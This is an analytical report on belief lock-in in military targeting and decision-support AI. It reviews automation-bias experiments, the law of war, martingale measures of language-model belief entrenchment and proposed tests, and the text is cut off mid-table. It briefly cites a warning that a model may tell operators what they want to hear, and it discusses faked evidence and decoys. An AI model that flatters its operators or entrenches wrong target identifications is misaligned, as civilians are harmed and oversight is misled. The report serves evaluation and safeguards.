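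Gospel is a system that generates targets for the Israeli army. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* gives the army's stated goal as a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike, but it also cites media sources who say that the analyst only confirms the target. A match is strong evidence for the target if the analyst reached a recommendation from other sources before seeing Gospel's. If the analyst saw Gospel's first, a match may mean only that the analyst found no reason to object.

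### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how readily people accept a machine's wrong advice. They ran the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

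Participants compared an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully covered. They gave a first answer, then usually received a recommendation, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

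The main comparison used AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. The advice was wrong only about half the time. For the rounds where people could make this mistake, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

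Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Their results give little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains it, because participants' background in AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took the test after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people.

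Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. They say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it includes 516 rounds for the cadets. That is almost as many as the total number of times the cadets would have received AI advice of any kind, which is about 524 (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions).

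The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice agreed with a correct first answer. A cadet who kept the answer in those rounds wasn't rejecting anything. Cadets were right 77% of the time during practice, and at that rate about 200 of the 229 cases counted as aversion would be rounds like these. Most would be even if time pressure had cut the cadets' accuracy to 60%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they trust themselves, not because they distrust the machine.

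### Officers who preferred human intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a more realistic setting. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system's interface and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

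*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

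The result is good evidence against the common assumption that officers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that they catch the computer's mistakes. If officers approved 80% of wrong nominations from human analysts and 70% of wrong ones from software, they would count as averse to the software while still approving most of its errors. Officers have good reason to demand more certainty when a strike endangers many civilians, but they should then demand it of human analysts too.

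An explanation that lists the sources behind a nomination could help an officer notice that the newest is seven years old, but one that confidently restates the record could make a wrong nomination look better supported. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

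In a third experiment, neither correct nor wrong advice from the machine made a statistically significant difference to decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 Australian officer cadets the role of a gunner with a remote weapon. The cadets watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and the cadets knew that the labels could be wrong. A sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

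Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. In the sharper version of one series, the published estimates imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over a label, which protects them from wrong labels but also leaves their own mistakes uncorrected.

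### What the experiments leave open

All three experiments recorded whether people accepted or rejected something, but lock-in concerns what they do afterwards. An officer who readily refuses bad recommendations may still be slow to withdraw an approval when a new report contradicts it. After their first answer, participants at West Point learned the adviser's opinion but received no new information about the aircraft, so the experiment couldn't show how far such information would have changed their answers.

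The machine at West Point was also wrong unusually often, with about half of its advice false. A system that an army chooses to use should be right much more often, which makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors by following automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 2% of nominations are wrong, an officer who reviews fifty a day has a 36% chance of encountering no errors that day, and after several such days approving everything will seem reasonable.

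A short survey also cannot reproduce the pace of a war. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on it, while a reviewer in a campaign may work through nominations for weeks with a commander waiting. Accounts conflict on how fast reviewers work in practice. The defence website War on the Rocks refers to reports that Israeli operators spent little time on each of Lavender's proposals. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

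Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". To answer this charge, an army would have to go beyond a list of approvals and show how long each review took, what data the reviewer had, and how often reviewers said no.

### Changing how reviewers work

An officer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. The West Point participants worked in this order, but no group saw the advice first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order helped. The procedure fails if the officer's queue contains only nominations, because the officer then knows the machine's answer in advance. Mixing in sites that the software did not nominate solves this but adds work.

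People may also become attached to their own first answer, so a third person should settle disagreements between the reviewing officer and the machine. Suppose 100 of the machine's 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the officer, using separate data, disagrees with 90 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones. The third person then has to examine 135 cases instead of 1,000. Ten errors remain among the 865 nominations on which the officer and the machine agree.

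Another option is to show the contrary evidence first, rather than alongside the supporting evidence, as the TADMUS display did. This takes little effort and makes the officer consider a rival explanation before accepting the nomination. An empty list can mean either that nothing contradicts the nomination or that nobody looked, so the display should state which sources the software searched and how recent they are. Seeing the objections first may also lead officers to reject correct nominations. If two reviewers see the evidence in opposite orders and reach different answers, the order may have determined the result, and the case needs another review.

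Giving the second reviewer separate data is the most valuable of these changes, because the others cannot reveal an error when nothing in the record points to it. At Minab, a recent photograph would probably have been enough to reveal the error. The data have to come from a different source, not a copy of the same record. However, a picture of lorries may mean little to a reviewer who hasn't read the informant's report about them. The two reviewers can get round this by writing down their judgements separately before comparing what they have.

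The last option is to limit the number of cases per hour. Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a finite resource, which suggests that a commander should ration it. Suppose a careful check takes 15 minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a hurried one takes a minute and catches 30%. An officer on an eight-hour shift has 480 nominations, of which 48 are wrong. An officer who hurries through all of them will miss about 34 errors, while one who carefully checks 32, which also takes the full shift, will miss less than one on average among those 32.

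But the 448 unreviewed nominations contain about 45 errors. If the commander attacks those sites, the limit does more harm than hurried reviews would have. The limit protects people only if nobody may attack an unreviewed target, and the force must then accept that some real military targets will escape while awaiting review.

### More options or fewer

These procedures deal with one nomination at a time. Software also affects which possibilities a commander considers in the first place, and writers disagree about the direction of this effect.

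Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that working with software widens the range of explanations soldiers consider. In the opening example, software flags a group of armoured vehicles as unusual because they are too spread out to be defending and too irregular to be attacking. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They have the software search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and it also looks for precedents. Without such help, Pfaff argues, separate staff sections would have to piece this together by hand and might dismiss the pattern as noise.

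The example is invented, and Pfaff admits that the older system he compares it with is an "intentional straw man". Even so, the example describes a sensible method, in which people state several explanations and then look for evidence that would distinguish between those explanations.

Talbert (2026) argues the opposite in *The Triage Trap*. In one scenario, aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can still refuse, but the workflow determined which options to show before the commander could weigh any alternatives. Careful review of the highlighted building doesn't solve this problem. If software ranks 200 sites and displays the top 20, reviewers may find every error among the 20 and never consider a lower-ranked site that would have served the same purpose with less danger to civilians.

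A longer list of lawful targets wouldn't necessarily be safer. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds a hundred such targets a year with software that produces fifty a day. The laws of war permit attacks on these targets but don't require them. Armies have held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and software removes that limit. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument, without experimental evidence.

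In Pfaff's example, the software helps people find several explanations for one group of vehicles, while in Shereshevsky's it supplies many targets, each with one explanation. The same program could do either, depending on how a command uses the hours saved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing about planning ammunition deliveries, say that staff could use the time to explore alternatives or to react faster, and warn that leaders may instead cut both the people and the time. Sixty saved hours would allow 240 careful checks of 15 minutes each, or 3,600 more approvals of one minute each.

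## What a requirement for open-mindedness would say

A command that saves sixty hours of staff work can use all of them to speed up approvals unless a rule requires more checks. The laws of war come closest to such a rule. They require an attacker to verify a target and to stop if it turns out to be civilian, but they set no numerical standards that an engineer could design to or a tester could test against.

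### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt, and Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

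More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran signed it without ratifying it, and Israel never signed, so it did not bind American forces at Minab or the Israeli army in Gaza. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duties to verify targets and to cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military as customary law, which binds every state. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, but since a revision in July 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

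Bruun and Bo argue that a state may breach these duties if it does not address bias in its military AI. They mainly mean bias against groups of people. The argument also applies to lock-in, because if software gives the same answer whatever input it receives, running it again before an attack verifies nothing. Bruun and Bo add that states and experts have yet to work out what specifically the law requires.

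Some requirements follow fairly directly. To verify a target, a system has to make at least one observation that would probably look different if the target were civilian. To make cancellation possible, it has to keep updating its estimate of how likely the target is to be military after the attack is approved, and contrary evidence has to be able to lower that estimate below the threshold for attack.

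The presumption of civilian status is easier to get wrong. It concerns what to do in doubt, so it belongs in the threshold for attack and not in the estimate. An engineer might instead build it in as a low prior probability that a target is military. If the software starts at 10% on a road where nine out of ten trucks belong to an army, its odds are too low by a factor of 81, and commanders who notice this will start to discount its figures.

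The treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough for the presumption to apply. Britain declared when it ratified that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. About one in eleven of the sites that a well-calibrated system rates at 0.91 is civilian, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is substantial doubt. Article 57 also doesn't specify to whom a mistake must become apparent. At Minab, the mistake was apparent to the analyst who left a note in 2019, but not to the commanders.

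The presumption in Article 52 also depends on what the attacker believes the building is. The record for the Minab site described a naval facility, so planners who trusted it had no reason to apply a rule about schools. Lock-in can therefore prevent the doubt that would have protected the building.

### The martingale property

Probability theory offers a standard that is easier to measure, called the martingale property. Under this standard, a sound reasoner's next change of belief cannot be predicted from its present belief. If a system rates a site at 0.8 and its designers know that the next report will raise such ratings to 0.9 on average, the system should already rate the site at 0.9.

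The property follows from Bayes' rule. Let H be the hypothesis that the site is military and let e stand for each possible observation:

average posterior = Σ P(e) × P(H given e) = Σ P(H and e) = P(H)

The first expression weights each possible posterior by the chance of the observation that leads to it. The second follows from the definition of conditional probability. Summing over all the observations gives P(H), because exactly one of them will occur.

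Suppose a site has a probability of 0.8 of being military, and a sign of civilian use appears at 80% of civilian sites and 10% of military ones. The chance of seeing the sign is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If it appears, the probability that the site is military falls to 0.33, and if it doesn't, that probability rises to 0.95. The weighted average is 0.24 × 0.33 + 0.76 × 0.95, which is 0.80 again.

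The estimate will rise about three times out of four, so the direction of the change is fairly predictable. But the rises are small and the falls are large, so the average change is zero.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test language models. They recorded a model's belief before and after it reasoned about a question, then fitted a straight line across many questions:

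change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

The score is the slope M, which should be zero for a sound reasoner. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to gain more than beliefs that start low. With M at 0.1, for example, a belief of 0.9 changes by 0.04 more, on average, than a belief of 0.5.

The questions came from three domains. Models forecast events from prediction websites, decided whether a conference should accept a research paper based on its abstract and reviews, and considered contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. He et al. tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which either reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of themselves. Because models often misstate their own confidence, GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and assigned it a probability. Its ratings correlated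 at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had positive scores, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. He and colleagues report 0.086 for paper reviews, but this matches the average only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With their signs kept, the average is about 0.057.

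These figures describe a single step of reasoning, but the effect can build up. If M is 0.037 and beliefs move away from 0.5, a belief that starts at 0.70 reaches about 0.79 after ten steps, even without any new evidence.

Telling the models to think critically made little difference. The average size of the score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 with an instruction to favour their prior belief, and the margins of error overlap. With debate, none of the 18 scores on forecasting differed significantly from zero, but some scores on paper reviews were above 0.2.

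He and colleagues tested whether the Martingale Score is related to accuracy by comparing it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In step-by-step forecasting, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. The relationship remained when the researchers controlled for factors such as the choice of model and prompt. They didn't find it for paper reviews, perhaps because decisions to accept papers are themselves unreliable.

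A positive score doesn't always indicate a fault. Suppose a cautious model starts at 0.6 for a group of sites of which 80% are military, and at 0.4 for a group of which 20% are. If it reasons well, its beliefs will move to averages of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives M a value of 2. The score therefore shows entrenchment only if the starting beliefs were about right, and checking this requires known outcomes. Errors in reading the starting beliefs lower the score, because if GPT-4o reads the first belief as too high and the later one correctly, the belief seems to fall.

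The experiment also measured how models reason over material they already have, not how they respond to a new report. All six models are much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026. The experiment is still good evidence that a language model's own reasoning can make it more confident without new information, and a reason to check for this effect in any model that reasons at length about a target before answering.

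### Why a frozen estimate passes

Suppose a system gives each of 100 sites a 0.8 probability of being military, and 80 of them are. The sign of civilian use appears at 16 of the 20 civilian sites and 8 of the 80 military ones.

| | Sites | Military | Correct estimate | Frozen system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign seen | 24 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Sign not seen | 76 | 72 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A system that ignores the sign and stays at 0.8 can pass both tests without ever revising its beliefs. If it also never moves from its other ratings, its Martingale Score is exactly zero, because there are no changes to predict from its prior. It is also calibrated overall, since 80% of the sites it rates at 0.8 are military.

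A force that attacked everything above 0.75 would strike all 100 sites. With the correct estimates, it would leave out the 24 with the sign and hit four civilian sites instead of 20.

Partial lock-in can pass too. A system that always moves half as far as it should ends at 0.57 for sites with the sign and 0.87 for the rest, and its average is still 0.80.

The missing condition is calibration given the evidence, which means that among cases with the same stated probability and the same kind of evidence, the share of true targets should match that probability. The frozen system fails this condition because it assigns a probability of 0.80 to a group in which 33% are military. The system that moves halfway also fails, because it assigns the same group 0.57.

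The full martingale property covers this condition. It rules out predicting a change of belief from anything the reasoner knows, including evidence already received. When somebody establishes what the site is, the belief should move to 0 or 1, and for the frozen system that move can be predicted from the sign. The Martingale Score does not detect this because it uses only the prior belief.

Nobody can check calibration for every pattern of evidence. Twenty yes-or-no signs give more than a million combinations, most of which will never occur in a test. A requirement therefore has to specify a manageable number of groups of patterns in advance. These should include the cases where lock-in is most likely, such as a new image that contradicts an old record, or one sensor that disagrees with several reports.

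### A draft requirement

A requirement for any system that estimates what a target is could start with calibration given the evidence. The other clauses in the table limit the damage when the system's probabilities are wrong. The figures are illustrative and assume that planners attack only when the odds that a site is a target exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. This threshold comes from the earlier example, where striking a civilian site counted as ten times worse than missing a target.

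| Clause | Illustrative figure | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration given the evidence | Within 5 percentage points for each group | Independent test office |
| Highest probability a stored record may supply | 0.988 | Commander, using likelihood ratios from testers |
| Maximum age of data | 17 months if 3% of such sites change use each year | Agency that owns the database |
| Evidence that suspends an attack at 0.95 | Likelihood ratio of 2 against the target | Commander, through the attack threshold |
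| Evidence that reverses the classification | Likelihood ratio of 361 | Agency that owns the database |
| Time to revise | 15 minutes for a 20-minute flight | Purchasing office and operating unit |
| Abort path | Stop order up to 2 minutes before impact | Purchasing office and operating unit |
| Planted evidence | Still suspends if the enemy fakes a sign at one base in five | Intelligence staff and testers who play the enemy |

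The limit on a stored record's confidence depends on how much evidence should be enough to stop an attack. The sign in the example is eight times as likely at a civilian site as at a military one. If planners want that sign alone to be enough, a record can start at odds no higher than 8 × 10 = 80 to 1, a probability of 0.988. The limit applies to confidence that comes from the database, so fresh, independent evidence could still raise the estimate above it.

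The same threshold determines how old the data may be. If 3% of such sites change use each year, a record that starts at 0.95 falls below 0.91 after about 17 months. This takes five months for rented offices, which change at 10% a year, and almost nine years for runways, which change at 0.5%. Once a record falls below the threshold, the system would need a new observation before it could nominate the site. Peacetime rates are too low once fighting has started, so the agency needs a second set for war.

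Suspending an attack should take much less evidence than reversing a classification. If a site has a 0.95 probability of being military, the odds are 19 to 1, and contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 lowers them to 9.5 to 1, just under the threshold. Classifying the site as civilian with the same confidence means moving the odds to 19 to 1 against, which takes a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361. This difference fits the law, which requires an attacker to hold back when in doubt but doesn't require proof that a site is civilian. It also prevents a single odd picture from reversing a classification in the database, although easy suspension makes the decision to attack less stable.

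A limit on revision time has to allow for the time a stop order takes to arrive. If a missile flies for 20 minutes, accepts orders until two minutes before impact, and an order takes three minutes to reach it, new information can affect the strike only if it leads to a stop order within the first 15 minutes. The time should be counted from when a report enters any of the force's systems. If it were counted only from when the report reached the targeting software, the Minab note could have stayed in its separate tool indefinitely without anyone breaking the rule.

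A decision-support system can have a simple abort path. When the estimate falls below the threshold, the software withdraws the approval and alerts everyone who holds the target, and a person has to approve it again. A weapon in flight is harder to stop if the enemy is jamming its link. The weapon could check the target with its own sensor and turn away if the result is unclear. Turning away is a reasonable default for an attack on a building, but perhaps not for a missile defending a crewed ship. A weapon that can neither receive an order nor check the target itself should be restricted to targets that are very unlikely to change before impact.

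Planted evidence needs different treatment depending on whether it suggests civilian or military use. Suppose the enemy fakes the sign of civilian use at one in five of the bases that would otherwise lack it. The sign then appears at 28% of bases, and its likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 2.9. It still lowers the probability that a site is a base from 0.95 to 0.87, which is enough to suspend the attack. If the enemy fakes the sign at half of those bases, the ratio drops to about 1.5, the probability falls only to 0.93, and the sign alone no longer suspends the attack.

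Evidence that makes a site look military should be subject to a stricter rule. If the enemy can fake it cheaply, it should never be enough by itself to put a site over the threshold for attack. Otherwise, a wooden tank could cause an attack on a farmhouse. The drawback is that the enemy can use cheap props to delay an attack on a real base until another sensor has observed the site.

The attack threshold affects most of the other figures, and it reflects how many military targets a force will accept missing to avoid hitting one civilian site. The commander or minister who answers for the attacks, not a contractor, should set it with legal advice and record it before the campaign, because the temptation to lower it comes later, as it reportedly did with Lavender. Likelihood ratios and rates of change are matters of fact, so people with no stake in a high number of targets should measure them.

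### What Directive 3000.09 already requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons be tested realistically against enemies who adapt, and that their AI resist spoofing. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or prompt its operator for further input. Officials must watch for changes in the operating environment that require new tests. Most autonomous weapons need another senior review if their intended targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially.

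These rules cover parts of the draft requirement, mainly the abort path and planted evidence. The directive's policy section doesn't limit priors or the age of data, and it doesn't require an identification to change as far as new evidence warrants. A weapon that mistakes a school for a base could reach it on time and inside the permitted area without exceeding any limit its software can detect.

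One exemption from the senior review covers a setting much like that of the Vincennes. It applies to autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision and select only equipment, such as missiles or aircraft, as targets. The exemption is reasonable because a ship may have only seconds to respond and such weapons have existed for decades. These weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests, which could include a test of how they revise an identification.

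The directive names officials who could set the missing numbers. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on what counts as a testable requirement for AI, and the director of operational testing oversees the standards for realistic trials.

### The gap on decision support

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers software inside a weapon that points out targets to its operator, but not a separate program such as Maven, which sends target nominations to many units. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call this a critical gap because such programs shape a decision before the person who makes it becomes involved. They list outdated data, planted inputs and confirmation bias among the ways these systems can fail. They also warn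 that a model may give operators the answers they want, which would strengthen their existing beliefs.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to decision support. They want a named person accountable for each attack, human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, a legal review of the software, and readable logs of its reasoning. The logs would help most against lock-in, provided they also record which evidence arrived and how much the estimate changed. Repeated review would add little if every reviewer sees the same record. None of the four measures would require the estimate to change with the evidence, so a system whose estimate stayed at 0.8 whatever the evidence could satisfy them all.

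Much of the American debate is about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. The choice would matter less for lock-in if the requirement applied to any software that produces or changes a target's identification, whether or not that software is part of a weapon.

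### Pending rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive's 2023 text and ordered yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

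The memorandum also defines the qualities that military AI should have. It defines reliability, for instance, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A system that always repeats its first answer could meet this definition unless "as required" includes revising that answer. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and a requirement on revision would fit well in those methods.

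Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June as part of the yearly defence bill. The draft would require ways to intervene in or end an attack, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. These records could show how estimates changed when contrary evidence arrived, which outsiders have been unable to learn about Minab or Lavender. The draft leaves much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

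Both the directive and the Senate draft rely on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Paul Scharre (2023), an analyst of autonomous weapons, called that phrase a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a growing number of states and campaign groups want such weapons regulated or banned. Governments have discussed rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text, but states disagree about whether the rules should be binding. If the text covers only weapons that select and attack targets themselves, programs such as Maven and Gospel will fall outside it, just as freestanding decision-support systems fall outside the American directive.

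## How resistance to the bias could be tested

A rule requiring estimates to change with the evidence is of little use unless testers can tell when a system breaks it. Most tests count right answers, but a system that never revises its first assumption still gets most answers right, because that assumption is usually correct.

### Why overall accuracy hides the fault

Suppose testers have 1,000 sites that old records list as military. Of these, 950 are still military and 50 have become civilian. A locked-in system repeats the record every time and is 95% accurate. Another system examines new images, correctly clears 45 of the 50 changed sites, and wrongly clears 40 of the 950 unchanged ones, so it is 95.5% accurate. On the 50 changed sites alone, the first system is 0% accurate and the second is 90% accurate.

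Recall, another common measure, is the share of real military sites that a system identifies. It is higher for the locked-in system (100%) than for the one that revises (96%). Precision, the share of sites labelled military that really are, ranks the two systems correctly, with 95% for the locked-in system and 99.5% for the one that revises, but a buyer who saw only the 95% might be satisfied with it.

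Testers need a separate score for cases in which the evidence contradicts the first assumption, as DERELAB reported for language models. They also need many more of these cases than ordinary use would supply.

### Twin runs

In a twin run, testers give the same reports to two copies of a system that start from different assumptions. The useful quantity here is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

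new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

Both copies should add the same amount for each report, so the gap between their log-odds should stay constant.

Suppose one copy of the program starts with a 0.90 probability that a site is military, the other starts with 0.50, and three independent reports then arrive. The table compares a correct program with a biased one that gives half weight, in log-odds, to any report that contradicts its current estimate. For such a report, the biased program treats a likelihood ratio of 4 as 2, and a ratio of 8 as about 2.8.

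| Report | Correct copies | Gap in log-odds | Biased copies | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.90 and 0.50 | 2.20 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 4 times likelier if civilian | 0.69 and 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.82 and 0.20 | 2.89 |
| 2 times likelier if military | 0.82 and 0.33 | 2.20 | 0.90 and 0.26 | 3.24 |
| 8 times likelier if civilian | 0.36 and 0.06 | 2.20 | 0.76 and 0.04 | 4.28 |

The correct copies end up agreeing that the site is probably civilian, while the biased copies reach opposite conclusions from the same reports. The gap in plain probabilities would be a poor measure of the bias, because even for the correct copies it rises from 0.40 to 0.49 before falling to 0.30.

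The test should fail a system only if the gap grows, because the gap can shrink without any fault in the system. If 3% of military sites become civilian each year, a sound ageing rule lowers the two starting figures to 0.87 and 0.49 after a year, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.99.

Testers need a way to set the starting assumption and read the estimate, but they don't need to know what the site really is or the correct likelihood ratio of any report. In a program with an explicit prior, they can set the assumption by changing one number. With a language model, they can change the text, giving one copy a record that lists a naval base and the other copy no record.

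To measure a model's belief, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, compared the scores it gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Commercial suppliers may not give testers access to these scores. Testers could instead ask the model for a percentage, but this is less reliable because the order of the questions can change the answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), an older model, GPT-4o, gave a median prior of 95% when it estimated likelihoods first and 80% when it estimated them last. Both copies in a twin run should therefore get the same questions in the same order, and testers should repeat each run to see how much the answers vary by chance.

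### Reordering and repeating reports

If a site hasn't changed, independent reports about it should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Suppose a system starts from even odds and receives one report that favours "military" by 8 to 1 and another that favours "civilian" by 8 to 1. The correct probability of "military" is 0.50 in either order. The biased program ends at 0.74 if the military report comes first and at 0.26 if the civilian report comes first. Testers should change only the order of arrival and keep each report's date, since a newer observation may deserve more weight.

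Language models can fail this test. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral items. Four of the model versions tested changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. Training can reduce the problem, at least on a narrow task. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that models trained on a Bayesian program's answers were unaffected by the order of evidence about a user's choices.

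In the repetition test, the system receives the same report again, perhaps as a summary or through another office, and its estimate should not change. Huang and colleagues ran a version of this test on two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, after training them on examples with correct probabilities. Eight successive relays of old evidence still moved the log-odds by about 1.0 and 1.1. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about three, enough to change a probability of 0.80 to 0.92 or 0.57.

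Huang and colleagues then trained the models to keep their estimates steady when reports were relayed and to change them correctly in response to new evidence. The drift fell to about 0.1. A model could also reduce drift by ignoring all reports, so the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same claim, one marked as a copy and the other as a new observation. The models made almost no distinction between the two before this training and about 78% of the correct distinction afterwards.

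These prompts stated which report derived from which. In practice, summaries often omit their sources, so testers should run the repetition test both with and without that information. Without it, no program can confirm that two matching reports share an origin, but it can reasonably be expected to give the second less weight than a report known to be independent.

### Seeded contradictions and decoys

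A system that never changes its estimate keeps the gap in a twin run constant and also passes the reordering and repetition tests. To catch it, testers have to plant evidence that should change its estimate and measure how much evidence and time the change takes.

In the earlier example of a site rated at 0.95, one contrary report with a ratio of 4 should be enough to suspend an attack, and three should bring the estimate below one half. If a system needs six such reports to lower its estimate that far, it is treating each ratio of 4 as roughly 1.6 to 1.8.

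Timing should start when the report enters any of the force's systems, as in the draft requirement. The trial ends when the estimate has fallen below the threshold and everyone who holds the target has received the withdrawal.

Two systems can also give the same answer now but differ in how much new evidence would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines this in language models by showing them a record of coin flips and then adding 8, 16 or 32 more flips. In targeting, the same issue affects estimates of how reliable a source is. An informant who was right in 6 of 8 checked cases and a sensor that was right in 600 of 800 both have a 75% record. If each is right in only 4 of the next 16 cases, the informant's record should fall to 42% and the sensor's to 74%.

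Testers can use decoys to check for the opposite error, changing an estimate too readily. Suppose a farm has a 5% probability of being military, and a picture shows a tank beside the barn. If the enemy has put out so many wooden tanks that such a picture is only three times as likely at a military site as at a civilian one, the probability should rise to about 14%, and a system that nominates the farm as a target has failed the test.

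The next table shows how five faulty systems would do, assuming that each has no other fault.

| Fault | Twin runs | Reordering | Repetition | Seeded contradictions | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its estimate | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives all evidence half weight | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Gives only contrary evidence half weight | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
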